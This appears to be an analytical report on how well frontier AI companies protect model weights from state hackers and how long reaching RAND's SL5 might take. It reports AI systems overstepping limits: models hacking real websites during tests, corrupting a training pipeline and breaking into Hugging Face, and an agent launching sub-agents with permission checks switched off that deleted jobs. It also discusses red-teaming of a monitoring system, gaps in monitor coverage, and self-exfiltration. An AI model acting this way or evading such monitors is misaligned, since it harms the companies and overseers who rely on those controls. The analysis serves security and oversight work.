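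*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about risk, and that they should be required to do more. Reuters could not independently verify the story, which appeared two days after the NSA warned that AI companies' undisclosed discoveries threaten widely used encryption.

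Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten their supply chains and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These steps could slow development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. But the companies can isolate networks and restrict access without anyone's permission, so they could start to close much of the present security gap by themselves.

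### What the reviewers could see

Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. Reviewers without that access have to rely mostly on documents, interviews and whatever the company volunteers. Their rating may be too low because they don't hear about a defence the company keeps secret, or too high because they believe a written policy that staff don't follow.

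The second mistake is probably more common, because a company's security depends on its weakest point and outsiders rarely get to look for it. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own models. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report by the security blog ai.rud.is. A tester looking for flaws is likely to find some, but inside access did make Anthropic's defences look worse in this case.

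The phrase "just below SL3" is also vague. It could describe a company that lacks one SL3 measure and has no SL4 or SL5 measures, or one that lacks one SL3 measure but has already built half of the SL4 and SL5 measures. The second company would need much less time to reach SL5.

Anthropic's objection matters less for SL5 than for SL3. Reviewers with full access might have rated the company at SL3 instead of just below it, but they would have had little reason to rate it at SL4, because Anthropic does not claim it can stop the most capable states.

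### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company protects model weights under its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is on a different scale from RAND's SL3. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently defend against those attackers.

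Excluding such states puts Anthropic below SL4, since RAND's experts gave standard state operations the top score for finding and using zero-days. Excluding sophisticated insiders may also put it below SL3, because RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders. Anthropic's policy has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition probably covers many of the engineers who run the models. The reviewers' rating is therefore close to what Anthropic's own description implies, though a company's real security can be better or worse than its stated scope suggests.

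Anthropic's statement is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about its competitors. The company gains little by admitting its own weakness, but it can't inspect other companies' networks, and its weakness looks more acceptable if they share it. The reviews in the Financial Times story covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they provide no evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, which gives it more control than a company that rents them but doesn't prove that its systems are secure.

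The report lists ten controls on access to weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people, a list of permitted programs, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard also includes demanding versions of the first three named here. The ten controls do not include an air gap, a shielded building or a chip that protects weights from its host computer.

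Anthropic may have other defences that it does not list. It also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so an outside reader cannot tell which controls are fully in place. Such redactions are reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but an independent reviewer could read the full text and publish only a verdict. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

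According to the 19 October 2026 update to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, the company has built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices. It runs workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It has also listed the controls it would need and begun to put them into production. Little of this effort has gone into physical security, and the company is still only planning to run finished models in isolated environments.

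In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. This is a worse sign for SL5 than the SL3 rating, because both RAND's benchmark and the draft standard are built around an isolated network. But Anthropic had not yet finished the prototypes, and it hoped that finishing them would give it a better basis for judging feasibility.

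### Why the ratings do not give a speed

In a talk in May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most AI labs were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3. Reviews reported 19 months later put two of the leading labs at or just below SL3. Any date for reaching SL5 extrapolated from these two assessments depends on the numbers chosen to represent them. The table works out the date for three pairs of numbers, all of which fit the words that Thiergart and the reviewers' sources used.

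| Level in May 2025 | Level in December 2026 | Gain in 19 months | Further time to SL5 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 years |
| 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 8.3 years |
| 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 33 years |

Small differences in how one reads "approaching" and "just below" change the answer by a factor of ten. Thiergart and RAND also judged different groups of companies, probably by different standards. The companies could have made real progress that the comparison doesn't show if Thiergart was slightly generous and RAND slightly strict, or the apparent progress could be an illusion if the reverse is true.

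Even one assessor using one method could not reliably extrapolate the trend, because the levels are not evenly spaced. The budget of the attacker that a system should stop rises from $1 million at SL3 to $1 billion at SL5. Companies may also advance in jumps. A company that spent three years constructing a shielded building and waiting for better chips might remain at SL3 throughout, then gain two levels in a few months.

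A company can also work hard just to stay where it is. ai.rud.is summarises three reasons Anthropic gives for expecting weight security to become harder:

- New data centres come online at providers whose security varies, so attackers have more places to try.
- AI models improve faster than defences do, which makes attackers more sophisticated.
- As the company blocks other ways of copying a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

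As attackers become more skilled and motivated, RAND's security levels get harder to reach, but its benchmarks don't change. A company could therefore meet more of the SL3 benchmarks each year while its chance of stopping a crime syndicate stayed the same.

Anthropic's documents allow a slightly fairer comparison, because the same company wrote them. Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and was still using the ASL-3 standard in August 2026. It had not formally moved to a higher standard in those 15 months, although it may have strengthened many individual controls.

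Companies seem to be putting more effort into security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, said that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former intelligence officers know how such operations work and can help a company look for planted employees. But they lose access to government records and current intelligence when they leave, so companies that hire them still need state help with vetting and early warning.

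### What the known breaches show

A successful break-in is firmer evidence than a rating because it limits how secure the affected system could have been at the time. If people with modest means got in, the system did not meet any level that should have kept them out. But the company's other systems may be much better protected, and the affected system may meet a higher level once staff have fixed the flaw.

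A few contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use the company's models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outsider in April 2026 and cut it off within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get the models' weights or any customer data.

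Using a model through a stolen key is much less serious than copying it, because the company can cancel the key. The case therefore shows that security on the vendors' platform was weak, but it is little evidence that the machines that store weights are also poorly secured. It is more worrying as evidence about detection, since the company needed an outside tip to discover that unauthorised people were using one of its best models.

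In September 2026, Rao reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that hackers had used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that a company can fix them. Such hackers have far fewer resources than a state, so their success suggests that a state could have broken in the same way, but not that it could then have reached the weights.

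Some of the most relevant failures involved no outside attacker. According to Mowshowitz, models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. The first incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter members of Congress sent to the company. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security".

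These were test environments, which a company may guard less carefully than its weights. Even so, a company wrongly believed for months that it had cut its models off from the internet. SL5 depends on an isolated network, so the air gap needs regular checks by people who assume that it has failed.

According to Mowshowitz, the failures that led up to the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included an unintended corruption of OpenAI's training pipeline by the company's own models. The models were already running inside the company, so this shows little about its outer defences. It does suggest the internal barriers were too weak to contain the models, and an outside attacker who got that far might have faced the same barriers.

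Anthropic could not fully reconstruct an internal incident because it was not logging the AI use of the employee involved, according to ai.rud.is. The employee had given an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters.

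Staff noticed the agents only because of the damage. A spy copying files would try not to cause any.

### Why an absence of known thefts is weak evidence

None of these incidents is known to have led to the theft of weights. This is mildly reassuring, because a clumsy thief would probably be caught. Copying several terabytes takes time and leaves traces, and Anthropic's controls include limits on outgoing data and central monitoring for unusual activity.

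A top-priority state operation would be much harder to notice. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the thief has good reason to keep quiet and use the model in private. The company may never find out, or may find out and not announce it. RAND's national-security interviewees knew of many attacks that never became public.

Suppose someone believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights, and that any such theft would have had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public by now. The lack of public reports should lower the 20 per cent estimate only to about 15 per cent. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 10 per cent instead, the estimate should fall from 20 to about 18 per cent.

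Partial monitoring causes the same problem inside a company. Anthropic's main monitor for misbehaving models examines only 0.2 per cent of one category of internal traffic, according to ai.rud.is. If the monitor picks requests at random and an agent makes 100 harmful ones in that traffic, there is about an 82 per cent chance that the monitor examines none of them. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had happened. The 82 per cent figure does not estimate a thief's chance of escaping notice, because this monitor looks for misbehaviour by AI models, not for people copying files.

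Controls can also fail in ways that hide the failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from human-feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biological content. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it could check only because it had stored the conversations. After a theft of weights, investigators would similarly depend on records that a skilled intruder would try to alter or delete.

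States may also not have tried very hard to steal models yet, because they can pay for access to many of them or train their own models on the outputs. If Anthropic is right that closing off those routes makes theft more attractive, the number of known thefts up to 2026 is a poor guide to the threat companies will face by the time they could reach SL5.

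## What companies have committed to and what they have reason to pay for

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have not promised to reach SL5 in their published safety policies, which set out how each company will respond when a model gains certain dangerous abilities. The highest level Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend is SL4, for models that could automate AI research. They recommend it for the whole industry and do not promise to reach it alone.

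The table covers six companies. The entries for Anthropic come from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and those for Google DeepMind come from the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The OpenAI entry comes from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The entries for Meta, Microsoft and xAI come from METR's December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and these three companies may have changed their policies since.

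| Company | Threshold | Security attached to it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Promise |
| Anthropic | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better for itself, roughly SL4 for the industry | ASL-3 is a promise, SL4 a recommendation |
| Anthropic | Automated research in key fields, including AI | Research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, roughly SL4 for the industry | The research is a company plan; SL4 is a recommendation that depends on rivals |
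| Google DeepMind | Misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ | Recommendation that depends on rivals |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial acceleration of AI progress | SL3 | Recommendation that depends on rivals |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of any of its AI research teams | SL4 | Recommendation to the whole field |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability | Safeguards during development, with no RAND level | Promise |
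| Meta | "Critical" risk | Protection of weights, and a halt to development if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Promise |
| Microsoft | Scale from low to critical risk | Protection of weights, and conditions for halting development | Promise |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds for misuse and loss of control | Protection of weights, and conditions for halting deployment | Promise |

SL2+ is Google DeepMind's own level. It extends RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its benchmarks, so it could consider itself at SL4 without taking most of the measures RAND lists.

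Halting deployment without halting development leaves a model's weights just as exposed to theft, because a spy can copy them as soon as training has produced them.

Anthropic's security recommendation for automated research seems too low for its stated aim. A developer should be able to argue that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including a team backed by a top-tier state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security roughly in line with SL4. But SL4 is meant to stop only the standard operations of leading states, and a model that could replace an AI company's researchers would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. SL4 would be enough if the most capable states had joined a credible safety regime, because Anthropic would then not require developers to treat them as threats.

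The closest commitment to SL5 is Anthropic's plan for "moonshot" research projects into ways to achieve unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched them. The company has promised to do the research, which may fail, but not to operate at the level of security it is meant to make possible.

Anthropic also changed what counts as automated research in July 2026. Under one of its two tests, AI progress must run at twice its earlier pace, and AI must plausibly be the cause. If research would otherwise have slowed to a third of its earlier pace, a model that tripled its speed would only keep progress steady. The model would not meet this test, although a state that stole it might get the same threefold help. It could still cross the threshold under the other test if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists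 and engineers at competitive cost.

### Why Google DeepMind addresses the whole field

Google DeepMind writes that the frontier AI field "as a whole" must adopt SL4 for automated AI research, because an attacker who can't steal one company's model may steal a similar one elsewhere. Suppose three companies have equivalent models and each has a 50 per cent chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one company's weights are stolen is about 88 per cent. If one company cuts its risk to 5 per cent, the chance falls only to 76 per cent. If all three do, it falls to 14 per cent.

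This argument is weaker when one company is well ahead, because attackers can't steal an equivalent model from a rival. It also doesn't apply to sabotage, because a backdoor in one company's model endangers that company's customers no matter how badly its rivals protect their own models.

Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk reflect the whole-field argument. The company may proceed with less than the recommended security if its protections match or exceed those on other models with similar capabilities. If three companies at SL3 all used this rule, each could cite the other two to justify staying at SL3.

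Anthropic describes the same difficulty as a collective action problem. Before February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the industry should do. It says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

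Anthropic makes two conditional promises to delay its work. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival that will soon match the model has strong protections, it will delay until its own are as strong. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival lacks strong protections, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but doesn't commit to it.

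### How firm the promises are

Even unconditional promises leave companies much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores predate the 2026 policies and cover much more than security, but similar language remains. In a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher welcomes the move to SL2+ but points out that the company will involve outside experts only "as needed", without explaining when that would be.

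OpenAI's promise is hard to check because the company has not tied it to a class of attacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls on OpenAI to name the attackers it plans to withstand, publish the results of attacks by competent testers, and adopt at least SL5 optionality as a goal, with a plan for reaching it. Without such details, an outsider cannot tell whether the safeguards for a "Critical" model are closer to SL2 or SL4.

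Companies can also rewrite a promise when it becomes inconvenient. In May 2025, the same month it published its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where before it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft. That may be right, but a company that has to meet a standard has an interest in finding reasons to narrow it.

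California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates the framework it published, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. One of RAND's larger secure facilities for running models would cost more than 270 times that maximum fine. The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to violate.

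### Why a company might not pay for SL5 alone

Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security because they don't bear all the harm from a breach and would fall behind rivals if they spent more. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer.

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these two reasons combine. Two companies, A and B, would each earn $10 billion without theft or security costs. SL5 costs a company $3 billion, and a company without it can expect to lose $4 billion to theft. If only one company adopts SL5, its work slows and $4 billion of its business moves to the other. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's, in billions of dollars.

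| Illustration | B stays as it is | B adopts SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays as it is** | 6, 6 | 10, 3 |
| **A adopts SL5** | 3, 10 | 7, 7 |

A earns $3 billion more by not adopting SL5, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So neither adopts it and each earns $6 billion, although each would earn $7 billion if both did. If the public also loses $20 billion unless both companies are protected, a joint move to SL5 would be worth $22 billion in total, but the companies would receive only $2 billion of that.

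If a law fined any company below SL5 more than $3 billion, each company would do better with SL5 whatever the other did, and neither would have to pay the fine. A subsidy of more than $3 billion for each company that adopts SL5 would have the same effect but would cost taxpayers a little over $6 billion. California's maximum fine for a single violation is about 3,000 times too small to change the result in this example.

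A private agreement could also work, since both companies would gain from it. But each would have to know that the other was keeping its side, and companies have good reason to hide the details of their security. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether its conditional promises apply. Besides finding faults, independent certification would therefore let companies make conditional promises that they could carry out.

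In general, a company in this model adopts SL5 voluntarily only if its own expected loss from theft, L, exceeds the cost of the security, C, plus the business it loses by moving alone, M:

L > C + M

In the example, L is $4 billion, which is below the $7 billion ($3 billion + $4 billion) above which both companies would adopt SL5 without any rule. If L were $2 billion, each company would earn $8 billion if neither adopted SL5 and $7 billion if both did, so the two would probably lobby together against a rule that benefited the public.

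### What research would lose

SL5 would require spending on buildings and guards, and it would also slow research. Besides the delays from strict compartments, researchers would have to wait for approval to run some experiments or install a tool. They might also lose unrestricted use of the newest models as assistants, which would slow them more as those models take over more of the research. A company working at three-quarters of its former speed loses three months of progress in a year, which may be its entire lead.

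Safety research could suffer more than other work. To learn whether monitoring catches a deceptive model, researchers have to try many attacks on the most capable model available, because results from a weaker one may not carry over. If a company allowed only a few dozen people to work directly with the weights, its interpretability researchers would compete for places with the people who make the model more capable. Stricter security would reduce the risk of theft but make it harder to find out whether the model is dangerous.

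Replacing outside software would take time too. Researchers use many small packages that volunteers maintain, and RAND's SL5 benchmark strongly limits software suppliers. A company could write its own versions, but fewer people would have used them and found their flaws. The company would also have to hire engineers to write them, which would increase the risk from insiders.

These drawbacks are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly the judgement of people who know the work, and their size is uncertain. Good internal tools could remove some of the delay. A company that fears theft also has reason to hurry, because a rival could catch up immediately by stealing its model. Strong security could therefore give the leading company more time for safety work, even if each experiment took longer.

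OpenAI has recently accepted a delay in training and extra computing overhead for a related purpose. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards.

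So competition does not always prevent a company from slowing down. But OpenAI acted after a public incident, and mainly to contain its own models. A theft of weights might never become public, in which case the company would face no such pressure.

### What could make SL5 worth paying for

One reply to the incentive argument is that weights are so valuable that companies already stand to lose a great deal if they are stolen. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting companies' internal models. Much of that value depends on having models that others lack.

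But how much a company would lose depends on who steals the model. A competitor that sold the stolen model cheaply could take many of the company's customers, while an intelligence service that used it in secret might take none. The threat from criminals and rival companies therefore gives a company a strong commercial reason to reach SL3, but the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop may mostly harm other people. A stolen model also loses commercial value when a better one comes out, although it may remain just as useful for building weapons.

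Governments could increase the return on SL5 by requiring it for valuable contracts. Companies could then compete for those contracts on security as well as model quality. But a company might build one secure site for the government's copy of a model and leave its other copies where they were. A thief could then steal the same weights from a less secure site, so the contract would have to cover every copy, including those that researchers use.

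Liability would raise L if courts made companies pay for harm done with stolen models. To win, a victim would have to prove that an attacker used a stolen model, which company it came from, and that better security would have prevented the theft. A state that stole the weights would try to hide the evidence for all three. Liability also gives companies less reason to prevent very large harms, since a company can't pay more than it is worth. Insurers might help by charging less for audited security, but they too would need a standard for pricing the risk.

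The leading companies could fund some of this work without new customers or laws. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI's business, has committed an initial $25 billion to philanthropy. A full-scale SL5 data centre might cost a comparable amount, in the tens of billions. Some AI companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors may legally weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns, though according to the essay they could face pressure not to use this freedom if the companies go public.

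A company that develops SL5 tools but doesn't use them yet avoids most of the loss of research speed, so M stays small. Companies can also share the cost, since the same secure chip or building design would serve all of them. This may explain why security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft standard even though neither company has promised to meet it.

### Securing internal models first

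A company could also lower the cost by protecting fewer models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", under which companies would give stronger protection to internal models that are riskier than their public ones, at least enough to stop OC4 operations. These include unreleased systems with new capabilities, versions without safeguards, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour.

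Under this proposal, a company would keep an inventory of its internal models and automatically check each one to decide whether it needs a full risk assessment. The assessment would consider what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach and what a thief could do with it. Without these checks, small variants made for safety research may go untested because nobody intends to release them. OpenAI already follows part of this approach by requiring safeguards for Critical models during development, but its rule would miss a model that nobody had tested or one just below the threshold.

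Internal models have no outside customers, so a company can isolate them without losing sales. In the earlier illustration, if this reduced C from $3 billion to $1 billion and M from $4 billion to $1 billion, the total cost would be $2 billion, below the expected theft loss of $4 billion. Each company would then protect its internal models without a subsidy or a rule, if those models accounted for most of the loss.

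The saving would be smaller for models that researchers use all day. If the newest internal model writes most of a company's code, isolating it slows the whole research programme, and M may hardly fall. A model organism that ten people study is much cheaper to isolate. Companies could begin with such models and learn which restrictions cause the most trouble before restricting the main research systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also recommends surveying staff first, because people who find the rules unbearable will leave or look for ways around them.

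A company gains little by protecting a version of a model without safeguards if the version it serves to the public is easier to steal. As Google DeepMind points out, someone who has a model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards trained into it. Differential security works best for a model substantially more capable than anything the company has released, and it works only until the company puts that model, or an equally capable one, on its public servers.

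## Published estimates of how long SL5 would take

Published estimates put SL5, or the option of it, between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2030. The estimated durations range from 12 months to five years, but much of that difference comes from authors using different starting points and different definitions of finished. None of the estimates covers how long a company would need without government help.

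Ladish (2024) gave the earliest estimate, five years, in a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Jeffrey Ladish runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team. The table lists his estimate and the main later ones. The last column gives the time from the date of the estimate, unless the source gives a calendar date.

| Source | Time given | What would be finished | Government help | Calendar date |
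|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | Up to 5 years | Some of the research | Thought necessary | February 2029 |
| RAND, May 2024 | "e.g., five years" | Critical measures against the most capable attackers, in place | Not specified | May 2029 |
| Poll reported by Dean, January 2025 | 41.5 per cent chance before 2028 | SL5 at one very large data centre | Not specified | Before January 2028 |
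| Dean, April 2025 | About 12 months from SL3 | SL5 for weights, in operation | Top-priority effort | December 2027 |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | 3 years, "ideally shorter" | The option of SL5 | Yes, alongside industry | May 2028 |
| Nevo, about 2025 | 2 to 3 years | The option of SL5 | Government leads | 2027–2028 if begun in 2025, 2029–2030 if begun in January 2027 |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | By 2028 or 2029, plus up to 6 months to activate | The option, then operation | Perhaps, for some gaps | Option by the end of 2029, operation by mid-2030 |
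| Anthropic, May 2026 | Doubtful within 1 to 2 years | Isolated networks | Not specified | Probably after May 2027 or May 2028 |

Anthropic's entry is the only one from a company that would have to do the work, and it covers only one part of SL5.

Some published statements are vague enough to fit almost any row of the table. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that fully implementing the top levels for protecting research ideas "might be years away". Other researchers have written that companies are at least several years away from meeting even a pared-down version of RAND's SL5 list.

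### Where the five years come from

Ladish took the five-year figure from RAND and said he did not know enough to judge it. RAND had not yet published its full report, so he was relying on a ten-page interim version and conversations with its authors.

In the summary of its full report, published in May 2024, RAND wrote that developing and deploying the critical measures against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gave five years only as an example, and the figure is probably the researchers' own rough judgement, since their interview questions did not ask about durations.

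RAND's examples of slow measures were physical limits on bandwidth, the hardware module for whole models, and fully isolated networks. But it thought companies could take most of its urgent steps within about a year if they prioritized them. Those steps include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

The five-year estimate changed meaning as people repeated it. Ladish first applied it to "some of the R&D" and then, in closing, to reaching SL5 itself. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* (2024) reported that the necessary measures could take five years to implement. All three versions go back to RAND, so they are not independent estimates.

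RAND also doubted that the work would start unless someone asked for it. By December 2026, 31 of the 60 months before RAND's date of May 2029 had passed. Companies had begun to prototype isolated workflows, and the Task Force had drafted a standard, but the hardware module for whole models did not exist and commercial AI chips still did not meet SL5's requirements. Engineers would have to do most of the hard work in the remaining 29 months to meet RAND's date.

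### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast is the most detailed. It supports AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and it gives a security level for the leading American and Chinese companies at six dates. To meet a level for model weights, a company must have a 95 per cent chance of holding out against the matching attacker for two months. Research secrets have a separate set of levels, which require the same chance of keeping a thief from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the month's most important 10 kilobytes.

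| Dean's forecast | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, American company | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Weights, Chinese company | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Secrets, American company | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| American staff with access to recent secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

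Dean's reasoning is mostly about incentives. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company used the weights in their daily research at the end of 2024, which kept the company at SL2. The company had little reason to tighten access in 2025, because the Chinese company DeepSeek was giving away models close to the frontier. In Dean's forecast, models start to speed up AI research noticeably in 2026, so a lead becomes worth protecting, and the company reaches SL3 mainly by restricting the fast connections out of its data centres.

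In the scenario, China steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027. The company that built the model moves to SL4, the US government learns of the theft within a month, and a top-priority government effort brings the company to SL5 by December. China reaches SL5 a few months earlier because it has already gathered its researchers and computers in one isolated zone.

Dean estimated that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimate is based on the answers of ten people at an online security workshop in January 2025. They considered a case in which the government discovers that China has stolen an AI model with a perfect score on a hacking benchmark, and gave a 33 per cent chance that the government would intervene urgently and raise security to SL5 within six months.

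But the answer combines whether the government would act with how fast it would succeed. If the participants thought it was certain to act, they gave it a 33 per cent chance of finishing within six months, which suggests that the work would take longer than that. If they thought it had only an even chance of acting, they gave it a 66 per cent chance of finishing within six months once it did, which suggests that the work would probably take less time. An estimate of 12 months does not follow from either reading.

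The December 2027 date draws on another question from the same poll, in which participants gave a 41.5 per cent chance that the Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 standards before 2028. Dean raised this figure because the scenario assumes faster AI progress and earlier government involvement than the participants may have had in mind.

In a larger poll in November 2024, 27 people at a workshop in Berkeley considered whether the government could put an entire frontier AI project at SL5 in under six months if it made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion. Six agreed, 15 disagreed and six were neutral. Seventeen agreed that no company would voluntarily and successfully reach SL5 without both government assistance and either legal pressure or strong incentives, and five disagreed. Because that statement combines assistance with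 pressure or incentives, the answers don't show which of these the participants thought companies lacked.

Dean's scenario for secrets also assumes that the last spy loses access when the project is cut from 200 researchers to 100. The January participants gave a 51 per cent chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers, chosen to avoid spies, would still include at least one spy or coerced person. If every researcher is equally and independently likely to be compromised, cutting the group to 100 lowers that chance only to 30 per cent. The scenario is also inconsistent about when secrets reach the fifth level. The table gives December 2027, while the text gives 2028, after another three to six months of work.

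### How the 2026 figures have held up

Dean's forecast for weights was 3.3 in December 2026. Security reviews reported by the Financial Times that month put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, slightly behind the fictional company. Dean's forecast reaches 2.9 in about April 2026 and 3.0 in June, so the real companies would be six to eight months late. This estimate is rough because the reviewers used RAND's levels, and Dean's are defined differently. The reviews rated the protection of weights, so they can't be used to check the forecast for secrets.

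Twenty months ahead, Dean predicted the date of SL3 to within a few months, which is a respectable result. It is weak evidence for the SL5 date, however, because Dean expected the company to gain 1.1 levels in the two years to December 2026 and then 1.7 in the following year, about three times as fast. In the forecast, progress speeds up because a theft is discovered, the government makes responding a top priority, and AI does much of the research. No theft of this kind has become public. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks also bear on Dean's date of December 2027, since Anthropic expressed them only 19 months before it.

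### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Dean's estimate is 12 months and RAND's is five years, but their end dates, December 2027 and May 2029, are only 17 months apart because the estimates start at different times. RAND's five years start from its publication in May 2024. Dean's forecast came out 11 months later, and its 12 months start 20 months after that, when the company has already reached SL3.

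The remaining 17-month difference may come more from different assumptions than from different opinions about the work. Dean assumes the strongest government effort and very capable AI, while RAND specifies neither. Dean's fifth level also covers only theft by outsiders, and the same forecast gives the American company's best model a 30 per cent chance of successfully copying itself out of its data centre in December 2027.

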